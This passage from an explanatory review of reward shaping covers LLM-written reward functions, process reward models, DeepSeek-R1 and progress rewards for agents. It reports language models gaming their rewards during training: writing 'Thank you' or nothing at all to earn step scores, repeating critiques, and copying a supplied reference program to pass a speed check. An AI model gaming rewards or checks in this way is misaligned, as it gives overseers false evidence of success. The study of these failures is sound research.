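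Most of the papers mixed shaping with the task, so the two cannot be separated. For instance, their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane or not to change lanes, even though a careful driver changes lanes to give a pedestrian more room. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely came with an explanation of which parts were the task and which were hints. If a car trained on such a reward drives badly, nobody can tell whether a bonus distorted a correct goal or the goal was wrong to begin with, and there is no base reward to return to.

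In the journal version of the study, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) added the count of rewards that left out something important. They chose what counted as important themselves, such as fuel use and passenger comfort, and they call the exercise highly subjective. The review also covers only one field and papers from 2021 or earlier.

Knox and colleagues found no car that drove in circles to collect reward, and they suspect that trial and error had already removed such behaviour. Trial and error may also explain why competent researchers published rewards that favour a crash over staying parked. They had adjusted the numbers until one learner, trained for a certain time, drove acceptably, so they had no reason to calculate what a crash was worth. A stronger learner, or the same one trained for longer, might find the behaviour the reward actually favours, as the larger networks did in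 Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

### Checking a reward against human rankings

The crash test compares only two drives. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to many comparisons with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the designer calculates how the reward and discount factor would rank the same examples. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the score as

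σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose a coach ranks the behaviors of the soccer player from the theory of shaping, with the long kick first, the slow dribble second, and endless tapping and never touching the ball tied for last. Based on the returns calculated earlier, a bonus of 0.05 per touch scores −0.18, a bonus of 0.01 scores 0.55, and the potential-based bonus scores 1. The designer would learn before training any agent that the larger bonus is bad.

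But the result depends on the examples. If the coach doesn't think to include a player who taps the ball forever, both flat bonuses score 0.33 and look equally good. The score also doesn't reflect how large a disagreement is. Ranking the dribble slightly ahead of the long kick lowers a reward's score as much as ranking endless tapping ahead of a goal.

### Language models as reward writers

Language models can also write rewards, as program code, from a description of the task. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions, trained agents on hundreds of them in parallel simulations, and had the model revise the best ones. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* argues that such searches offer little insight into why the rejected rewards fail, and examines those failures directly.

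In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated-robot tasks. Each condition normally had ten training runs. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for five of the grid tasks. "After revision" means the model rewrote its reward up to three times after short trials.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
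|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap: cross lava through a gap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms: find the goal among four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| DoorKey-8×8: get a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor: find a key by searching a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup: get a key, open a door, pick up a box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |

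The model's first attempts helped on the three tasks that agents rarely solved without shaping. They hurt performance on LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents could already learn something from the plain reward. The rewards written by people also hurt performance on these two tasks, though only slightly on LavaGap.

The quality of the first attempts also varied widely. In a separate test on DoorKey-8×8, the researchers trained agents on five of the model's rewards, using the same five random seeds for each. They estimated that differences between the rewards accounted for 96 percent of the variation in success.

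Two faults recurred. The first was reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step add up and outweigh the reward for the task. One DoorKey reward gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. The second was misreading the interface between the reward code and the game. In MiniGrid, for example, action 0 means "turn left" and action 2 means "move forward", but some rewards treated these numbers as compass directions. Others relied on information that the game wasn't documented to provide.

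### Does revision help?

Before each revision, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes. If its average reward was above 0.5 but it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, the program warned the language model of possible reward hacking. In one DoorKey run, the first reward included 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29 percent of trial episodes. The model removed that bonus and made other changes, and the final agent reached 99 percent.

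The prompt for revisions contained a general list of common faults as well as the diagnoses, so the improvement from 58.3 to 97.6 percent on DoorKey can't all be credited to diagnosis. When the researchers removed both and gave the model only the agent's results, its revised rewards reached 68.6 percent on DoorKey and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. With the list but no diagnoses, they reached 87.6 and 70.7 percent. General advice therefore seems to account for much of the gain, although on DoorKey chance could explain the differences between the list-only score and the scores with both and with neither.

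In a fairer test, the researchers gave each model a full description of the interface and warnings about common faults before its first attempt. They ran this test on DoorKey and KeyCorridor with Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

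Revision may still help. DeepSeek's first attempts reached 99.5 percent on DoorKey, which left almost nothing to improve. The test could also have missed a real gain, because each comparison had only ten runs and the results varied widely. But writing better instructions takes fewer resources than running repeated trials. With the fuller prompt, every reward used in the comparison passed an automatic check for interface errors.

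The warning for reward hacking can also be wrong. High reward with little success may mean that an agent is exploiting a bonus, but it may also mean that the agent is learning as intended and has reached the key but not yet the door. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing this warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. Two robot-running tasks had no measure of success, so the program recorded every run as a failure and warned of hacking each time. The model responded by removing useful parts of its rewards.

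Short trials can also mislead both people and automated searches because the results can depend on how skilled the agent already is. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent several times, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared how well the copies did the actual task. On a robot-arm task, the comparison was unstable or favoured a reward for early progress while the agent was weak. Once the agent had improved, the comparison favoured a reward closer to the real task.

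Using the progress reward for a short time and then switching gave a peak success score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for the task reward alone. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.163 and 0.022. These are averages of eight runs that varied widely. Wu and colleagues also found no single schedule that worked best for every set of rewards written by language models. A designer who chooses between rewards after a short trial may therefore discard the one a skilled agent needs because another suits a beginner better.

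## Progress rewards in the training of language models

Language models also learn from rewards, and on long problems, as in soccer, those rewards can be rare. A model that writes forty lines of algebra may be rewarded only if the last line is right. Developers have tried rewarding the intermediate lines, but some models then learned to write lines that scored well without ever reaching an answer.

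### Training on the final answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. An episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit. Because answers are finite, developers usually set γ to 1, so a reward at the end counts in full however long the answer is.

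*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes how this works for mathematics. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

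Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's A is positive and less likely if it is negative. When one answer in 16 is right, it gets an A of 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. When all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This happens often on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. In *TEV*, a paper on training agents for long computer tasks, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate that groups of eight fail completely 66 percent of the time when p is 5 percent, and 92 percent when p is 1 percent. Even a group with one success gives little information about the failures, because an attempt with a single slip near the end gets the same A as one that went wrong at the start.

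### Scoring the steps

A process reward model is a second neural network that reads a solution and scores each step. To train one, Lightman and colleagues had people judge individual steps of mathematical solutions, and in 2023 released the judgements as a data set called PRM800K. A cheaper method is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and use the share of attempts that reach the right answer as the step's score.

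Process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 answers to each competition problem in the MATH dataset. Its choices were right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for a single answer and 57.4 percent for the most common answer. But the model that wrote those answers had never been trained against the scorer, and a model that is can learn to produce whatever gets a high score.

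### When step scores add up

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step is the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Cheng and colleagues give an example from one of their training runs, in which a model had to rotate a complex number. It wrote three steps of planning, which they call thinking, then six steps of calculation with several mistakes. The table shows the scores, the sums, and the values under a rule that uses the minimum instead.

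| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (calculation) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (calculation) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (calculation) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (calculation) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (calculation) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
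| 9 (calculation) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The scorer correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps here, but adding the scores causes a problem. Training on the sums makes the planning steps more likely and all the calculation steps less likely, including the two with good scores. A model that stopped after step 3 would score 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt, and another planning step would add most of a point.

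Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, on summed rewards like these. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for the right final answer.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case even closer to the soccer robot repeatedly touching the ball. A model was trained to judge answers and write critiques of them, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became very long. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the scorer check for repeated arguments first, much as a soccer designer might count only the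 first touch.

### Taking the minimum instead

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. In the example, the planning steps now get −0.70, so the model no longer learns to favour planning from an attempt that failed. Padding an answer with extra steps doesn't raise its reward either, because a hundred steps that score 0.9 have the same minimum as ten.

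In practice the method uses a softer version of this rule. It multiplies each score r by a weight

exp(−r/T)/Σ exp(−r/T),

where the sum runs over all the steps, and then adds the results in the usual way. A small T puts most of the weight on the worst step. With the value used in training, 0.1, step 7 in the example gets about 82 percent of the weight.

| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five benchmarks |
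|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | About 30 at step 80 |
| Right final answers | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

On one benchmark, training with step scores also matched the accuracy of training on final answers in about 30 percent as many training steps. The combined reward's lead on this model is not very secure, because 4.5 of its 5 points over final answers alone come from a single benchmark, a set of competition problems called AMC23. But the combination also came first with two other base models, beating the next best reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

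Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the model trained on step scores alone, its accuracy fell sharply at around training step 270 while its process reward rose. It had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's design. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it scores a polite opening without access to the text that follows and cannot detect that the solution is missing.

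Using the minimum probably contributes as well. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest response is one harmless line. In the rotation example, the three planning steps alone would have a minimum of 0.75, well above the −0.70 for a real attempt. The rule removes the reward for repetition, but the model can still earn a reward without attempting the problem. Checking some final answers helps because it rewards the model for solving the problem.

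Checking the answers didn't fully solve the problem. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined reward. The answer checker began marking some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

### Why DeepSeek left process rewards out

DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning tasks without a neural reward model for either steps or whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such models proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, lists two more reasons from DeepSeek's account. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

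The simpler approach worked. R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It could already solve some problems before this training, whereas a soccer player that moves at random hardly ever scores. If a model has a 15.6 percent chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts in a group fail only about 7 percent of the time. DeepSeek's result is therefore good evidence that a model that already succeeds occasionally can do without progress rewards, but weaker evidence about tasks that the model almost never completes.

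DeepSeek kept some additional rewards. One, as large as the reward for accuracy, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Such a reward does little by itself to improve accuracy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a model was trained to answer questions about charts with only a format reward, its reward rose 4.7-fold but its accuracy only 1.1-fold. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, which made its output easier to read but slightly less accurate. For general requests without a checkable answer, DeepSeek did use learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

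### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose this chance is 20 percent at the start. A good first step raises it to 50 percent, restating the question leaves it there, and another good step raises it to 80 percent. If the reward were the chance itself, the three steps would receive 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so the model would get as much for restating the question as for the first good step, and could get it again by restating the question again. If the reward is the change in the chance, the steps receive 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and a mistake that then cuts the chance to 10 percent receives −0.7.

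When Setlur and colleagues trained models with the first kind of reward, a strong solver's chance of success from each point in the solution, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

The change in the chance of success has the same form as a potential-based bonus, with the chance as the potential and γ equal to 1. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final chance minus the initial one. The final chance is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so in the example a right answer would gain 0.8 and a wrong one would lose 0.2, whatever steps the model took. The classical theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end. Here it is 1 after a right answer, but this does no harm because the final potential equals the base reward.

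However, a bonus that telescopes completely would also add nothing useful here. If each step got credit for its own change and all later ones, the total would be the final result minus the chance before that step. The chance before the step is the same whatever the model writes next, so on average training would push the model in the same direction as the final answer alone. Setlur and colleagues instead give each step the credit

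Q + αA.

Q is the model's chance of success after the step, and α is a weight. A is how much this one step changes the chance that a second solver, called the prover, will succeed. The bonus is informative because it leaves out the later changes, but this also means the classical guarantee no longer applies, since a step that helps the prover may not help the model.

The choice of prover therefore matters. Using the model as its own prover gives the same training as rewarding final answers alone. A very strong prover almost always succeeds and a very weak one almost never does, so most steps barely change either one's chance of success. A suitable prover can be made by giving the model K attempts and counting a success if any of them is right. Suppose a step raises the chance of a single attempt succeeding from 10 to 30 percent. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 34 to 76 percent,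 which is a clear signal. With K = 32, it rises from 97 to almost 100 percent, so the step looks nearly worthless. K = 4 worked best when Setlur and colleagues used the rewards to guide a search for solutions.

Setlur and colleagues also trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Both became over 7 percent more accurate than when trained with a learned score for the final answer alone, while learning from about a sixth as much data. The smaller model was the best prover for both. They note that earlier process rewards with automatic labels had improved on final-answer scores by only 1 to 2 percent.

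### Progress rewards for long computer tasks

Hu and colleagues work with agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as turning six months of messy sales files into a clean database. Progress on these tasks is harder to measure than the correctness of a single mathematical answer. To measure it reliably, they build each task backwards. A program first creates the complete correct answer, then damages a copy of the data and gives that copy to the agent. Because the program has the correct result of every stage, it can grade unfinished work without a learned judge. They made 1,170 such tasks.

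The grade Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of scores for the stages. No stage can score higher than its weakest prerequisite, so a plausible total that the agent calculated from a wrong table earns nothing. Φ also falls if the agent overwrites good work. On each turn the agent earns a quarter of the change in Φ, and the whole attempt earns

R = (1 if the agent submits work that passes a strict check, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ at the end.

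Classical potential-based shaping would set Φ to zero at the end. Hu and colleagues deliberately don't. All failed attempts would then earn the same total, and a group of failures would again teach the model nothing. They accept a changed objective in return for being able to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. (By contrast, Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims that a learned bonus for chatbots leaves the best policy unchanged. But its formula doesn't set the potential of the finished answer to zero either, so the bonus can favour one answer over another.)

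In one test, Hu and colleagues ran 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the database task. None of the 192 attempts earned the reward for passing, so a model trained on that reward alone would have learned nothing from them. Φ, however, varied within every group.

They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The share of attempts that fully solved a task rose from 12 to 16 percent on 18 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, and from 4 to 10 percent on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Given five attempts per task, the trained model solved five Agents' Last Exam tasks, up from three before training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved five, but its average score, which includes credit for partial work, was much higher (0.62 compared with 0.40).

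The table compares different rewards for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the tasks from Agents' Last Exam.

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Passing only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Passing, plus the level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |
| Passing, plus the change in progress at every turn | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |

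An agent rewarded for its level of progress keeps earning reward by staying in a good state, just as a soccer player given a flat bonus keeps earning it by staying on the ball. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way made longer attempts and more often ran out of space before submitting anything. The effect was mild, though, and the number of solved tasks differed by only one. The two versions also differed in how they passed credit back to earlier turns.

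### Would the ranking rule stop the soccer player?

Hu and colleagues' reward gives a passing attempt 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so every pass ranks above every failure. Darwin United's fitness function ranked results above ball skills in much the same way.

Suppose a soccer player trains on this reward, with Φ measuring how close the ball is to the opponents' goal at the final whistle. Tapping the ball earns nothing in itself because only the final position counts, so the player cannot accumulate reward by tapping it repeatedly. A match with a goal always earns more than a match without one. The rule therefore prevents the failure in the original story.

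A player that never scores can still earn more than one that does, because the player has to choose a policy before it knows whether a shot will go in. A cautious player that always keeps the ball just in front of the goal and never shoots earns almost 0.25 per match. A bolder player shoots and scores in 19 percent of matches, but in the rest it loses the ball and ends with a Φ of 0, so on average it earns 0.19 × 1.25, or about 0.24.

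Hu and colleagues show that a less successful policy can earn more reward only if its success rate is less than 0.2 below the other policy's and its failures end much closer to completion. They add that their results would show any such distortion, because they report how often agents pass the strict check. This is a fair answer for the trained models, whose pass rates rose. But 0.2 is a wide margin on hard tasks. Qwen3.8-27B started with success rates of 12 and 4 percent, so in principle a policy that never succeeded could have earned more reward than the starting model.

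Their tasks make this unlikely, because an agent rarely has to risk finished work to submit it. The danger is greater when the last step can undo earlier progress, as a shot at goal can. Reducing the weight on progress from 0.25 to 0.05 would shrink the margin to just under 0.05. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's formula does, the weight cancels out in groups where every attempt fails, so reducing it needn't weaken learning from them. Hu and colleagues used 0.25 throughout and didn't tune it.

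### Passing the check without doing the task

All of these methods rely on the final check being right. Wang and colleagues warn that it can accept lucky guesses with invented reasoning. That fault is in the base reward, so adjusting the step scores will not remove it.

Sparse rewards can make such a fault worse. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics chips. Smaller models often reused the reference program supplied for comparison, which passed the check without any new work. The researchers explain that when a model can't write a correct program, these copies may be the only attempts in their group to earn a reward, so training reinforces them strongly. In a group of 16, a single copy would get the same A of 3.87 as a single right answer. A reliable progress reward might help by giving some credit to genuine but unfinished attempts.

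Switching to a more capable model reduced the copying but didn't solve the problem. The stronger model improved the simple operations and left unchanged the compute-heavy ones that were worth improving. The researchers then gave a reward of zero to any program that used the ready-made operations.

*Kevin* covers models during training, so it can't show how often finished models behave this way. The *SpecBench* gap described earlier comes from finished coding agents, but it includes honest mistakes, so it doesn't measure the rate of reward hacking either.

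### Where the soccer analogy breaks down

A soccer player that scores ends the episode and gives up all future rewards for touches. A language model can pad its solution first and still answer at the end, and with γ equal to 1 it loses no reward by answering late. If each step of padding scores 0.9 and there is room for a hundred, the padding earns 90 and a right answer adds to that. A perfect learner trained on summed scores would therefore pad and then solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues' model stopped solving because its own calculations tended to be wrong and wrong steps reduced its reward. This makes it more like the humanoid robot that stood still to avoid falling than the player that tapped the ball.

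A soccer simulator counts touches correctly, and the designer's only mistake is how much reward to give for each one, but a process reward model can also misjudge the step it is scoring, as it did with "Thank you". Capping the scores or taking their minimum corrects how they are combined, but the model can still misjudge a step. Hu and colleagues avoid misjudgements by grading against a hidden answer, but few real tasks have one.

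A soccer robot usually starts from random movement, while a language model is already skilled when this training begins. A penalty for moving away from the original model therefore keeps it close to something useful. DeepSeek and Cheng and colleagues both included a small penalty of this kind, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, summing the step scores still made training collapse at training step 25.
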